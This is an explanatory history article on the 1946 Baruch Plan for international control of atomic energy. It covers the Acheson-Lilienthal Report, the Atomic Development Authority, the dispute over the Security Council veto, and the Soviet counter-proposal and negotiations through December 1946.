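# The Baruch Plan and whether international control of atomic energy was achievable

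## What was international control of atomic energy meant to prevent?

The Baruch Plan was a United States proposal for the international control of atomic energy, which the financier Bernard Baruch presented to the United Nations on 14 June 1946. "International control" then meant binding international regulation of atomic weapons and of the materials and plants needed to make them. Under the plan, an international body would have owned or managed every activity that could lead to a bomb, in every country, and the United States would eventually have given up its own bombs. The Soviet Union refused the plan, and the talks were deadlocked by the end of 1946. In August 1949 the Soviet Union tested its own bomb, ending the atomic monopoly that the United States had held since July 1945. Historians still disagree about whether the two governments could have reached an agreement during those four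 years.

### The material a bomb needs

An atomic bomb works by fission, the splitting of atomic nuclei. When a neutron, one of the particles in an atom's nucleus, strikes the nucleus of certain heavy atoms, that nucleus splits and releases energy and more neutrons, which can split other nuclei. If enough of the right material is brought together, this chain reaction spreads through it almost instantly. In 1945 bomb designers had two such materials, uranium-235 and plutonium, which are called fissile materials.

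Only 0.7 per cent of natural uranium is uranium-235, according to the Atomic Archive's explainer *Why Uranium and Plutonium?*. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which is useless as a bomb material because it tends to absorb neutrons without splitting. Extracting the uranium-235 was the hard step. The two forms are chemically identical, and an atom of uranium-238 is only about 1.3 per cent heavier, according to *The Manhattan Project*, a history of the wartime bomb programme. Engineers therefore had to sort atoms by this small difference in weight, and they built three plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, to do it. One bent streams of charged uranium in a magnetic field, another pushed uranium gas through a porous barrier, and the third used the tendency of lighter atoms to collect near a heat source in a tall column. All three were needed to produce enough uranium-235 for the war's only uranium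 bomb, according to the Department of Energy's *The Uranium Path to the Bomb*. Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* puts the cost of Oak Ridge alone at about $1.19 billion by the end of 1945.

The second route to a bomb used plutonium, as the Department of Energy's *The Plutonium Path to the Bomb* describes. Plutonium has to come from a reactor, which people in the 1940s called a "pile". In a pile fuelled with uranium, some of the uranium-238 absorbs neutrons and turns into plutonium. Because plutonium is a different element from uranium, chemists can extract it without sorting near-identical atoms. One pound of plutonium still requires about 4,000 pounds of uranium, according to the National Park Service's *Producing Plutonium*. The piles at Hanford, in Washington State, supplied the plutonium for the first test and the Nagasaki bomb.

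Advocates of control could make use of these difficulties. In *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, the American study usually known as the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) stressed that uranium is the only natural substance able to sustain a chain reaction. Thorium can also yield bomb material, but only with a fair amount of uranium to start the process. They observed that protection against misuse would be vastly harder if atomic energy could come from clay or iron. They also doubted that anyone could soon reproduce on earth the fusion of light atoms that powers the sun. They were too confident about this, since the United States achieved fusion in a weapon in 1952, but their point about uranium still held because that weapon needed a fission bomb to set it off.

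The same physics also made control difficult. A reactor that uses natural uranium to generate electricity also produces plutonium, and a plant that enriches uranium for fuel can, with changes, enrich it for bombs. Truman and the prime ministers of Britain and Canada acknowledged in a joint declaration of 15 November 1945 that military use depended in large part on the same methods and processes as industrial use (Truman Library, 1945). A country with a large power programme could therefore have most of what it needed for a bomb without having broken any promise not to build one.

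### The fear of a race and of sudden attack

*The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945), written by seven scientists at the bomb project's Chicago laboratory before the first test, warned the American government in June 1945 that secrecy would protect the country for a few years at most. Soviet physicists had understood the basic facts of nuclear power in 1940. The United States could not corner the world's uranium either, because the Soviet Union covered a fifth of the earth's land and was very unlikely to have no deposits of its own. The scientists guessed that other nations might need three or four years to overcome the American head start and eight to ten to draw level. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb four years after Hiroshima, in line with the first guess.

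Franck and colleagues also thought that a bigger stockpile would not make the United States safe. A rival who expected to be outgunned would have more reason to strike first, and could hide bombs in major American cities in advance and explode them together. They calculated that ten tons of atomic explosive might destroy the industry and most of the population across 500 square miles or more. If no agreement came, the only protection they could think of was to disperse the country's cities and factories. Their reasoning assumed that the victim could not reliably retaliate. Later strategists based deterrence theory on the opposite assumption, but in 1945 bombs were few and only aircraft could carry them to a distant enemy.

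Barnard and colleagues also worried that the United States' political institutions and its reluctance to start wars would put it at a disadvantage in any contest of surprise, so that its monopoly might turn into a weakness once other states had bombs. They noted that some people did not expect this to happen soon, and argued strongly that no other country had the industry or experience to repeat the American effort. The dispute mattered for policy because a government that expected to keep its monopoly for decades had much less reason to trade it away.

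The scientists could only speculate about Soviet wishes because they had no access to the Soviet leadership. Franck and colleagues supposed that Russia, too, would shudder at the thought of losing Moscow and Leningrad in an instant, and they concluded that only a lack of trust, not a lack of desire, could prevent an agreement. This conclusion leaves out the possibility that a government might fear the bomb and still want one of its own.

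### Why a ban looked inadequate

Many people's first reaction to Hiroshima was that governments should outlaw the weapon. Barnard and colleagues began with that idea but abandoned it because a treaty that banned bombs and left mines, separation plants and piles in national hands would give each country no assurance beyond its neighbour's word. The Chicago scientists had already argued, more bluntly, that no nation could stake its existence on other nations' signatures. Every government would know how quickly a lawful plant could be turned to making bombs, and would suspect the others of preparing to do so. That suspicion would give each government a motive to start secret work of its own, in case a rival had already begun.

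Banning all forms of atomic energy would have removed the ambiguity, and Barnard and colleagues reported that responsible people had suggested it. Few of the scientists wanted to give up the peaceful uses. Barnard and colleagues quoted the findings of a wartime panel, including Oppenheimer and Enrico Fermi, that expected demonstration power units within a few years. The panel valued atomic energy even more for research than for power, and thought its greatest benefit might be in treating diseases such as cancer.

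Franck and colleagues had already shown how the hope of atomic power complicated control. Their simplest method was to ration uranium ore, allowing each country too little for large-scale separation. Hospitals and laboratories would still have had radioactive materials, but nobody could have developed atomic power. The alternative was to allow unlimited production and keep exact accounts of every pound of uranium mined. Countries that wanted atomic power therefore had to let officials track the material through their mines and factories, and how much authority those officials should have became one of the main disputes of 1946.

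The governments that called for control admitted in their November declaration (Truman Library text) that no system of safeguards could by itself guarantee against a nation bent on aggression. Barnard and colleagues asked only that a workable system give clear danger signals, early enough for other nations to act, if any state began to move towards atomic war. By that standard, control could succeed even if a determined government might one day break out of it, as long as it could not do so secretly or suddenly.

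### The United Nations and its commission

The United Nations, which was to arrange international control, was only a few months old in 1946. It had 51 member states, each with one vote in the General Assembly. The eleven-member Security Council was responsible for peace and security. Five of its members (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) held permanent seats, and any one of them could veto a decision. Most members of the Assembly were closer to Washington than to Moscow, as the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control* points out, so the veto protected the Soviet Union from a hostile majority.

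In the November declaration, the American, British and Canadian leaders had proposed a United Nations commission on atomic energy. Soviet ministers surprised the Americans by accepting the idea at a conference in Moscow in December. They insisted on only one change, that the commission answer on security matters to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The Assembly set up the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, or UNAEC, on 24 January 1946, in the first resolution it ever passed. The UN General Assembly's voting record for the resolution (1946) shows 47 states in favour, four not voting and none against. The resolution itself, the UN General Assembly's *Establishment of a Commission*, gave a seat to every state on the Security Council and to Canada. It told the UNAEC to make specific proposals for four things:

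- the exchange of basic scientific information between all nations for peaceful ends;
- control of atomic energy to the extent needed to ensure that states used it only for peaceful purposes;
- the elimination from national armaments of atomic weapons and of all other major weapons of mass destruction;
- effective safeguards, by inspection and other means, to protect states that complied against those that cheated.

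The UNAEC could only make recommendations, and its mandate was taken almost word for word from the November declaration. Its work was to proceed by stages, each building the confidence needed for the next. Truman and the two prime ministers had suggested starting with an exchange of scientists and information, followed by a survey of raw materials, but the Assembly's resolution left out this sequence. Neither text settled whether the United States should give up its bombs before or after the safeguards were working, so members who disagreed on this could all vote for the mandate.

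### People and dates

Harry Truman was the American president throughout the period, and Joseph Stalin was the Soviet leader. James Byrnes, Truman's secretary of state until early 1947, dealt with Vyacheslav Molotov, the Soviet foreign minister. Dean Acheson, Byrnes's deputy, chaired the committee that prepared American policy. David Lilienthal, head of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal agency that ran dams and power stations, led the committee's consultants. J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist among them, had directed the Los Alamos laboratory that designed the bombs. Baruch, an adviser to presidents since the First World War and by then 75, represented the United States on the UNAEC, and Andrei Gromyko represented the Soviet Union.

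Most of the dates below appear in both the Department of Energy's account and Wu's *The Baruch Plan* (1972), a study for the US Congress. Wu dates the Soviet test to 23 September 1949, the day Truman announced it. The date for the Acheson-Lilienthal Report comes from a State Department press notice, *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946).

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 16 July 1945 | The United States explodes the first atomic device, in the Trinity test in New Mexico |
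| 6 and 9 August 1945 | American aircraft bomb Hiroshima and Nagasaki |
| 15 November 1945 | The United States, Britain and Canada propose a UN commission |
| December 1945 | The Soviet Union agrees to the commission at the Moscow conference |
| 24 January 1946 | The General Assembly creates the UNAEC |
| 28 March 1946 | The State Department publishes the Acheson-Lilienthal Report |
| 14 June 1946 | Baruch presents the American plan |
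| 19 June 1946 | Gromyko proposes a treaty banning atomic weapons, with measures to enforce it to follow |
| 31 December 1946 | The Soviet Union abstains in the UNAEC's vote on Baruch's proposal |
| May 1948 | The UNAEC reports a stalemate |
| 29 August 1949 | The Soviet Union tests its first atomic bomb |

### What it means to say that a window was missed

Whether this sequence could have ended otherwise is a counterfactual question, a question about what would have happened if an earlier event had gone differently. One example is whether the Soviet Union would have accepted the American plan if Baruch had left the veto alone. No document can directly confirm an answer, so historians have to argue from what the people involved wanted, knew and were prepared to give up.

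An outcome is contingent if a small, realistic change in events could have altered it. It is overdetermined if it had several causes, each enough to produce it. Suppose that Stalin would have refused foreign inspectors on any terms, and that the United States Senate would have refused on any terms to give up the bomb. A more tactful American negotiator would then have changed nothing. A more trusting Stalin would have changed nothing either, because the Senate would still have refused. A failure with a single cause is not overdetermined, but it is still far from contingent if nobody could realistically have changed that cause.

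Governments missed a window if they could have reached an agreement at the time, did not, and could not have reached one later. The claims that agreement was possible then and impossible later need separate evidence. There was no window to miss if agreement was impossible at the time, however sincere the proposals. If agreement remained possible later, governments lost years and perhaps a great deal of safety, but they still had the chance to agree.

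Discussion of 1946 tends to concentrate on the first claim and take the second for granted. Whether the window closed in August 1949 depends on what "agreement" means. That is the natural date, since from then on two rivals had bombs to surrender and each would have had to trust the other's count. If "agreement" means limits on atomic weapons, the window did not close in 1949, because American and Soviet leaders signed agreements limiting their strategic weapons in Moscow in May 1972, a few months before Wu's study appeared. Those agreements left both arsenals in place. If "agreement" means the removal of all such weapons from national hands, no later agreement has achieved it, but that alone does not prove that one was impossible, just as the deadlock of 1946 does not prove that one was impossible then.

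## How would the Acheson-Lilienthal and Baruch plans have worked?

Most of the American plan of June 1946 came from the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, which Lilienthal and four other consultants wrote in a little over seven weeks. Oppenheimer, one of the four, did more than anyone to shape it, according to *The Manhattan Project*. The other three were executives from the chemical company Monsanto, General Electric and New Jersey's telephone company. The consultants toured Oak Ridge and Los Alamos and unanimously gave up on inspection as the main safeguard, for reasons that explain almost everything else in the plan.

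### Why inspectors could not have policed national plants

If a treaty had banned only bombs, inspectors would have had to work out whether a lawful national plant was being used for an unlawful purpose. Barnard and colleagues took advice on this from a War Department committee chaired by Manson Benedict, whose company had designed one of the Oak Ridge plants. They concluded that inspectors would have to watch every stage of every route from ore to bomb, because no single checkpoint would be reliable enough. They cited an estimate that one diffusion plant, which pushed uranium gas through a porous barrier, would need 300 inspectors. The inspectors would have to check meters and accounts, question people of any rank, and keep track of where scientists, and probably students, were working.

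The consultants did not show where the figure of 300 came from, and they thought the human difficulties mattered more than the numbers. An inspector would need to know as much about a plant as the people running it, and few people with that knowledge would want to spend their careers auditing and looking for bad faith. The consultants thought the job might attract the sort of man who had joined the prohibition squads that hunted for illegal alcohol. Inspectors would also fall behind the science, and could not search intelligently for a factory that worked on a principle they had never heard of. They would cause friction as foreigners with special privileges and access to industrial secrets, and the consultants expected Americans to resent this as much as anyone. Sooner or later some official would obstruct or bribe an inspector, or be accused of it, and the governments would quarrel.

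Later experience supports only part of this argument. The International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, has recruited competent inspectors and sent them into nationally owned plants for decades, which the consultants would not have expected. But Iraq ran a secret programme to enrich uranium in the 1980s while the agency was inspecting the sites Iraq had declared. The agency has also never inspected the major nuclear powers' military plants in the way a ban on bombs would have required in 1946.

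### How ownership would have made a mine a warning

The Acheson-Lilienthal Report proposed to end every country's legal right to carry out dangerous activities, meaning any step that solved one of the main problems of making a bomb: getting the raw material, turning it into uranium-235 or plutonium, and building the weapon. An international body, the Atomic Development Authority, would do all of this work instead.

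The consultants explained the advantage with the example of a uranium mine. If any country may mine uranium for peaceful use, an inspector who finds a mine has learned very little and has to follow the ore to see how it is used. If only the Authority may mine uranium, any other mine is itself a violation. The consultants called this a "red light" because nobody would need to wait for evidence that the owners meant to misuse the ore. Similarly, a government that built its own pile and claimed to want only electricity would be breaking the law whatever it intended, as would a government that interfered with one of the Authority's plants.

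This would have made inspection much easier without removing the need for it. The consultants expected the Authority to carry out large-scale, systematic inspection only for raw materials. Elsewhere its staff would learn what they needed through their other work. Engineers who visited a licensed reactor to advise its operators would also see how the operators were using it. Staff who worked with a country's power industry could notice an unexplained demand for electricity, which separation plants used in enormous quantities. The consultants admitted that a government could hide a single mine or building, but they thought it could not hide the whole effort from mine to bomb, on a scale large enough to threaten anyone, because it required so many large and unusual operations.

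To detect violations, the Authority's geologists would have needed a permanent right to enter any region and survey it again as knowledge improved, although the consultants hoped that surveys would gradually rule areas out. If the Authority suspected a site it had no right to enter, the consultants suggested that it take its evidence to a body such as the International Court, which could ask the government concerned to let the Authority in. They conceded that this left many questions unanswered. The court could only make a request, so a government with something to hide could refuse, and other governments would have to decide whether to treat the refusal as a warning.

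### The work of the Authority

The Authority's first job would have been to gain control of the world's uranium and thorium, since no later step could safely begin until it had. Barnard and colleagues included thorium in case some uranium escaped control. They wanted the Authority to own or lease all useful deposits, do all the mining, run the refineries and keep the stocks. It would have sold by-products such as vanadium and radium through ordinary commercial channels.

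The Authority would also have built and run all separation plants and all piles that produced plutonium, and taken over Oak Ridge and Hanford. The consultants regarded these plants as the most dangerous part of the industry. Because the Authority would have designed them, it could have made them easy to check, for example by choosing a separation method that simplified the accounting. It could also have left a deposit in the ground if nobody could audit it properly. Its piles would have produced a great deal of heat as well as plutonium. The Authority could have supplied this heat to the host country as steam or electricity, and the country would have decided how to distribute it.

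More surprisingly, the consultants gave the Authority sole charge of research into atomic explosives. They thought the agency could recognise new dangers only if it knew what was possible, and that banning such research would leave everyone ignorant of a weapon still at an early stage of development. They also meant research to attract good scientists, who might join an organisation at the front of their field but would never join a police force. An international staff would therefore have learned to design bombs, although the consultants were willing to leave this until a late stage.

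Governments and companies could have done the remaining work under licence. The clearest case was the use of radioactive tracers, small amounts of radioactive material that researchers follow through a body or a chemical process. Small research reactors were also safe, because they would contain and produce too little fissile material to matter. The consultants were less sure about power reactors of 100,000 to 1,000,000 kilowatts, but thought them safe enough with some supervision. The Authority would approve each reactor's design and lease the fuel to the operator. It would allow no opening through which an operator could insert uranium or thorium to make new bomb material, and it might require fixed structural parts of iron or lead.

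Only the Authority's plants could supply fuel for these licensed reactors. The consultants calculated that every kilowatt from a safe reactor would require about one kilowatt from a dangerous one, so about half of all atomic power would remain an international monopoly. It would also be several years before the Authority had enough fuel to license any power reactors.

### What would happen if the system collapsed

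The Authority could not have defended its plants against the country they stood in. Barnard and colleagues thought a United Nations guard could be little more than a token. They wanted the charter to require that plants and stocks be spread among countries, so that if one government seized those on its territory, others would have similar plants on theirs. The Authority would also keep its stocks of bomb material as small as it could. Barnard and colleagues estimated that a government would need a year or more after a seizure to make enough bombs to affect the outcome of a war, which would give other countries time to respond.

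Baruch was less reassuring in June, when he said that a government that seized a plant might have a bomb within twelve months, or much sooner if it had prepared in secret. The two estimates are compatible because Baruch was estimating the time needed to build one bomb, and the consultants the time needed to build a useful number. He added that presumably no country would start a war with only one. Secret preparation was the more serious difference, because it would give the government planning the seizure a head start over those reacting to it.

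Spreading the Authority's plants across several countries also meant that, if the system broke down, each country would be about a year from having bombs, including some that might have taken much longer on their own. The consultants accepted this risk because they believed that the American monopoly would end within five to twenty years anyway. They also argued that, as long as the plants and stocks were all in the United States, other countries could rely for their security only on American good intentions or secret programmes of their own. Each side's safety during the transition would have depended on the stages by which the plan took effect.

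### Denaturing

The licensing of power reactors relied on denaturing, which means mixing fissile material with another isotope, a form of the same element with a different atomic weight, in the hope of making it useless for bombs but still usable as fuel. Chemical methods cannot remove the added isotope, so a government that leased denatured fuel and wanted a bomb would also need a plant to separate the isotopes.

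Barnard and colleagues claimed that denatured material would not make an effective explosive by any method then known, unless someone removed the added isotope. Removing it would take considerable engineering skill and complex installations, though smaller ones than those at Oak Ridge or Hanford. They estimated that a government that diverted the fuel from one licensed power reactor would need two or three years to make a small number of bombs. They also warned that new developments might make denatured material usable in explosives, and cited this as one reason the Authority should keep reconsidering what was safe.

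Denaturing attracted so much public attention that Leslie Groves, the general in charge of the bomb project, called together twelve of the project's scientists to explain it. The State Department released their statement on 9 April 1946, twelve days after it had published the report. The scientists wrote that denaturing alone could not provide adequate safety. Building the separation plants and processing enough material for a significant number of bombs would probably take one to three years, or only some months if the plants already existed. Unless other governments were reasonably sure that no such plants existed, they would be unwise to count on even a year's delay.

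The scientists also acknowledged that, for some explosives, denaturing would greatly reduce a bomb's power but would not prevent one from being made. This claim was weaker than the report's, although two of the scientists, Oppenheimer and Charles Thomas of Monsanto, had also signed the report. The scientists still thought denaturing would help. In his June speech, Baruch kept the leasing of denatured fuel in the plan but said the public seemed to have overestimated the protection that denaturing gave.

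Secrecy prevented any of them from giving the technical details, which are now well known. Denaturing uranium-235 means diluting it with uranium-238. Uranium that contains only a few per cent of uranium-235 cannot explode, but someone who starts with it has already been spared most of the work of separation. By the standard formula for separation work, raising natural uranium from 0.7 to 4 per cent uranium-235, a typical level for reactor fuel, takes about three-quarters of the work needed to reach the 90 per cent used in weapons. This is why the April scientists could say that the plants for removing the denaturant need not be as large as Oak Ridge.

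Plutonium is harder to denature, because a mixture of isotopes that works as reactor fuel can also work in a bomb. The isotope that would denature it, plutonium-240, tends to split on its own and release neutrons, which can start the chain reaction before the bomb is fully assembled. An early start makes the explosion much weaker. However, plutonium-240 can also take part in an explosive chain reaction, and better bomb designs reduce the effect of an early start. In 1962 the United States tested a bomb made with plutonium that it classed as reactor-grade, and it disclosed the test in 1977.

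The case for international ownership of mines and production plants did not depend on denaturing, so this failure does not weaken it. But the plan's promise to leave half of atomic power in national hands would have been harder to keep. Reactors fuelled with plutonium would have had to be classed as dangerous, and the Authority would have had to run them itself or close them. The consultants had foreseen that the Authority might need to take back an activity already licensed to governments, but did not say how.

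### What Baruch changed

According to *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), a working paper on the lessons of the episode, Baruch adopted the Acheson-Lilienthal report "with important modifications". He kept the Authority, its control of dangerous plants, its monopoly on research into explosives, its licences and the spreading of plants among countries. The table compares the two plans on the main points.

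| | Acheson-Lilienthal Report, March 1946 | Baruch's speech, June 1946 |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership of mines | The Authority owns or leases the deposits and does all the mining | The Authority has "dominion" over uranium and thorium, with arrangements that vary from deposit to deposit |
| Penalties | None specified; a violation warns other countries to act | The treaty fixes severe penalties, as immediate and certain as possible |
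| Veto | No change proposed; the Security Council might oversee the Authority | No permanent member may use its veto to protect a violator |
| Stages | Raw materials come first and knowledge of bomb design last; negotiators settle most of the rest | The charter fixes the stages or the way of moving between them; most disclosures wait for ratification |
| Existing bombs | The United States stops making bombs at some unspecified stage; no country owns any once the plan is in full operation | Manufacture stops and countries dispose of their bombs once control is working and penalties are in place |

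The two plans differed less on existing bombs than people often assume. Acheson's committee stressed in its covering letter to the report that the plan did not require the United States to stop making bombs when the talks began or when the Authority opened. Baruch proposed that production end after the control system had come into effect. The committee had left that option open, but his announcement made it an American condition. He also said that a country would need a guarantee against other weapons, and "perhaps" against war itself, before it gave up a winning weapon. If he meant this literally, this condition could have delayed disarmament indefinitely.

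Baruch changed less about mines. The consultants had already allowed for leases instead of ownership, and Baruch still wanted complete information about the world's uranium and thorium. But he did not require the Authority to do all the mining, and he asked for as little interference as possible with existing private, corporate and state arrangements once control was in place. Under his plan, a mining company might have kept its mine and worked it under supervision. Private or national mining would then have been a less clear warning sign, because some of it would have been legal.

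Baruch's largest addition was punishment for violations. He listed five offences that the treaty should penalise: possessing or using a bomb, possessing or separating material suitable for one, seizing the Authority's property, wilfully interfering with its work, and running a dangerous project without its licence. He wanted governments to treat these as international crimes and suggested that they could punish individuals, as the Allies were then doing at Nuremberg. The consultants had described how the world would learn of a violation but had left the response to other countries, "alone or in concert", whereas Baruch wanted it settled in advance.

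### Why Baruch made his changes

Truman asked Baruch to lead the American side on 17 March 1946, the day Acheson's committee sent the report to Byrnes, according to *international control*, a history page from OSTI, the Department of Energy's technical information office. The Senate would have to approve any treaty, and Baruch had influence there that the consultants lacked. When the State Department published the report eleven days later, Byrnes called it only a basis for discussion. In practice, Baruch now had to either build on a plan he had not written or publicly reject it. People have explained what he did next in four ways.

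Baruch's own explanation was that the consultants' plan did not protect the United States well enough. The best evidence that he and his staff believed this is a private record of a talk with Oppenheimer at Baruch's home on 5 April. In it Hancock, a banker and one of Baruch's closest advisers, said that everyone had known what Germany and Japan were doing before the war but had not prepared. He doubted that Americans would be willing to attack a country with atomic bombs merely because it had broken the rules, and called this the crux of the matter. Hancock feared that nobody would act on the warning the consultants' plan produced, and fixed penalties were a response to that fear.

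Others have attributed Baruch's changes to the interests of private industry. Baruch had made his fortune as an investor, and his advisers included bankers and a mining executive. This fits the softer language on mines and the request for little interference with business. It does not explain the demand for punishment or the attack on the veto, which were the changes that mattered most in the talks. Baruch also left the Authority in complete charge of every plant that produced dangerous quantities of fissile material, which he would have been unlikely to do if his main aim had been to keep atomic energy in private hands.

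Acheson and Lilienthal, who had both disliked Baruch's appointment, suspected that he made the changes out of vanity, because he did not want to be the messenger for other people's work. Enforcement was the obvious place to add something of his own, since the consultants had said so little about it. Vanity may well explain why he was determined to change something, but it is less useful for explaining why he chose these changes, and Truman approved them before the speech.

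The least charitable account is that the plan was propaganda, with terms the Soviet Union was bound to refuse so that it would take the blame. Zaidi and Dafoe lend this some support, concluding that by mid-1946 the American administration had given up whatever hope it had in international control. But officials may have expected the plan to fail without designing it to fail. Hancock's note is evidence against the idea that the penalties were only for show, because two months before the speech he was privately worrying about whether the United States would enforce a treaty it had signed. Concern for American security seems the best explanation of the penalties, and business interests may have shaped the terms on mining. This evidence doesn't settle whether Truman's government would have carried out the bargain if the Soviet Union had accepted it.

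### Did the veto matter?

A permanent member of the Security Council that broke the atomic treaty could have used its veto to block its own punishment. Baruch said that the veto must not protect countries that broke their promises about atomic energy, but insisted that he wanted to keep it unchanged on other subjects. He argued that if a government could seize a plant and build a bomb within a year, other countries could not spend months debating how to respond. He also thought that a treaty without guaranteed punishment would be another renunciation like those that had failed before the war.

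Gromyko objected that the proposal contradicted the Charter, and called it "light-minded" of Baruch to suggest that only would-be violators wanted a veto, according to Columbia Journalism School's *1946*. Acheson, the newspaper columnist Walter Lippmann and Truman's secretary of commerce, Henry Wallace, objected instead that the voting rule would make no difference if a great power broke the treaty. The other powers would then have to go to war or watch the treaty collapse, and they could make that choice regardless of any UN veto or majority vote. Wallace wrote to Truman in July 1946 that once one party had broken the treaty, the others would be free to respond as they saw fit, even by declaring war.

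This reply is persuasive about the case that worried Baruch most, a Soviet violation. While the American monopoly lasted, any serious punishment would have meant an American war, and the president and Congress would have decided whether to fight it. Hancock's doubt about American willingness strengthens the critics' case, because if Americans would not attack a violator, abolishing the veto would not change their minds. Baruch's best defense is that a promise made in advance, with written penalties, might have made it harder for Americans to back out.

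In other cases the veto would have mattered more. Baruch's rule would have stopped a permanent member from using its veto to shield a small country that broke the treaty. The Security Council can also impose penalties short of war, such as ordering every member of the United Nations to cut off trade with an offender, and without the veto a majority could have imposed them on a great power. A trade ban might have worked against a government at an early stage of a secret programme, but it would probably have come too late against one that had seized a plant and expected to have bombs within the year.

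The critics also passed quickly over a legal difficulty. The Charter recognises a right of self-defence when an armed attack occurs, and a secret uranium mine is not an armed attack. A country that went to war over one might therefore be accused of aggression, whereas a vote of the Security Council would have authorised it to act. But the negotiators could have dealt with this without changing the veto, by specifying in the treaty which violations would entitle the other parties to use force.

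The veto would have done the most damage in the Authority's daily work. If a permanent member could block an inspection, a licence or a survey, the Authority might never find a violation. After a conversation with Baruch in October 1946, Acheson insisted on a clear distinction between enforcement and inspection, according to *Memorandum of Conversation*, a record by Ross, an adviser to the American delegation. A plan that removed the veto from inspection but kept it for punishment would have preserved the warning that the consultants thought essential. Baruch went further and asked the Soviet Union to give up its main protection against a hostile majority in return for a power to punish that would have added little against a great power.

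## What did the Soviet Union propose, and would Stalin have accepted control?

Gromyko answered Baruch on 19 June 1946, five days after his speech, by proposing a treaty that would ban atomic weapons and leave the means of checking the ban for later. Over the next two and a half years Soviet diplomats formally accepted more inspection, but they never accepted international ownership or gave up the veto over punishment. Soviet telegrams that historians have since obtained show that Stalin personally approved some of these concessions while his bomb programme went ahead.

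### The draft convention

Gromyko quoted the main terms of his three-page *Draft international convention to prohibit the production and employment of weapons* (1946) in the Security Council two years later. The record of that session, the UN Security Council's *Three Hundred and Twenty-First Meeting* (1948), shows that states that joined would have had three months from the convention's entry into force to destroy all their atomic weapons, finished or unfinished. They would have had six months to pass laws with severe penalties for violators. Some later writers give six months as the deadline for destroying the bombs, probably because they confused the two periods. The states would also have promised not to use atomic weapons in any circumstances and never to make or store them. Any violation would have counted as a most serious international crime against humanity.

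Only the United States would have had anything to destroy. It could still have blocked the treaty, because the treaty needed approval by the Security Council and ratification by half the signatories, according to the N.Z. Press Association's report of the speech, *Russian Views on Atomic Energy*. Any country could have signed, including those outside the United Nations.

The draft provided for no inspectors. Gromyko instead proposed that the UNAEC set up two committees, each with a delegate from every member. One would organise the exchange of scientific information, and the other would look for ways to prevent the harmful use of atomic energy. The second committee could have discussed inspection, but governments might already have signed the ban by then. Gromyko also insisted on keeping the veto "in any circumstances".

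Many delegates understood him to mean that each government would punish its own violators and nobody else would act. On 31 July he told a private committee meeting that they had misinterpreted him and that the Security Council could impose sanctions, according to the N.Z. Press Association's *Atomic Energy Control*. His correction did not answer Baruch's objection to the veto.

### The case for a ban first

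In the 1948 session, Gromyko gave the fullest defence of his position that a ban on atomic weapons should come before international control. He argued that control exists to make sure governments keep a promise, so inspectors would have nothing to enforce until governments had outlawed the weapons. He accepted that inspection of atomic plants could and should supplement the ban.

This was a fair objection to the American order. Under Baruch's stages, international officials might have surveyed Soviet uranium while American factories lawfully kept making bombs. But Gromyko's order had the same fault in reverse, because the United States would have destroyed its bombs before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building one. Critics quoted in the Otago Daily Times' *Soviet's Proposal* (1946) complained that Gromyko wanted a prohibition without inspection or sanctions unless the Security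 Council agreed to them, which seemed unlikely.

When opponents pointed out that a government might break the ban, Gromyko replied that the same could be said of any international agreement, and that countries signed agreements all the same. His reply leaves out how much more a hidden bomb matters than most broken promises. A government that discovers a breach of a trade treaty can usually retaliate later with little harm to itself, but if it discovers a secret atomic arsenal, it may be too late to respond.

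The draft would also have protected the Soviet Union poorly, because without inspectors Moscow could not have known whether the Americans had destroyed all their bombs or hidden some. A government that expected the treaty to take effect would surely have wanted inspections. Either Soviet officials meant the draft as an opening bid, with inspection to follow, or they did not expect the United States to accept it.

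Walter Bedell Smith, the American ambassador in Moscow, called the Soviet proposal "thoroughly disingenuous" in *The Ambassador in the Soviet Union (Smith) to the Secretary of State* (Smith, 1946). He saw it as an attempt to win moral leadership while obscuring the basic issue of inspection. He doubted that a logical refutation would be enough and suggested that Washington offer to discuss the control of all weapons. Smith was judging how the proposal would look to the world, and he had no better access to Stalin's intentions than other foreigners.

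### From the first meeting to the vote

In its first month, the UNAEC found that its members were far apart. According to the UN Atomic Energy Commission's *Report to the Security Council* (1946), a small subcommittee met informally five times in early July under an Australian chairman. He reported that its members disagreed about whether to negotiate a ban separately or as part of a general plan, what controls such a plan needed, and how the control system should relate to the United Nations.

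On 24 July Gromyko told a closed meeting that the Soviet Union would not accept the American plan. Nuremberg Media's *Andrei Gromyko Flatly Rejects Baruch Plan at United Nations* (2021) places this in the Security Council, but he more probably said it in the UNAEC's Committee 2, which was comparing the American and Soviet plans and met that day. A week later the committee took up a seemingly easier question, asking a panel of scientists, one from each member state, whether effective control was technically possible.

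The scientists met almost every day in August and had a report ready by the end of the month, but they did not formally adopt it until 26 September. They found nothing in the available facts to suggest that effective control was technically impossible. They set aside whether it was politically possible and which system would be best. The Soviet member voted for the report, which committed his government to very little because he was agreeing only that science did not rule out control. He also recorded a reservation that the committee's information was limited and incomplete, so he regarded most of its conclusions as hypothetical and conditional.

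The delegates then agreed unanimously, on 8 October, to study the safeguards that each step of production would need, from mines to reactors, and they met about twice a week to do so. In November the UNAEC decided to send the Security Council a report by 31 December, because some of its members would lose their seats at the end of the year. Baruch used this deadline to force a decision. On 5 December he presented the findings and recommendations he wanted in the report. In the text, which Gromyko sent to Moscow, Baruch now described a ban on atomic weapons as an essential part of control, though inadequate on its own (Wilson Center Digital Archive, 1946). Both governments therefore wanted a treaty that banned the weapons, but they disagreed about what had to accompany the ban and when.

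Meanwhile, the General Assembly had been discussing general disarmament, and on 14 December it unanimously adopted a resolution calling for treaties that combined a ban on atomic weapons with international control and inspection. The Soviet Union voted in favour. The system was to operate "within the framework of the Security Council", which appeared to protect the veto. But the resolution assigned the work to special organs, whose powers would come from the treaties that set them up. If the treaties gave them enough power, these organs would not need the Council's permission for each inspection.

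This did not bring the UNAEC any closer to agreement. On 17 December Gromyko said he needed more time, and he stopped taking part in the discussion. His colleagues approved Baruch's principles on 20 December and drafted the report without him.

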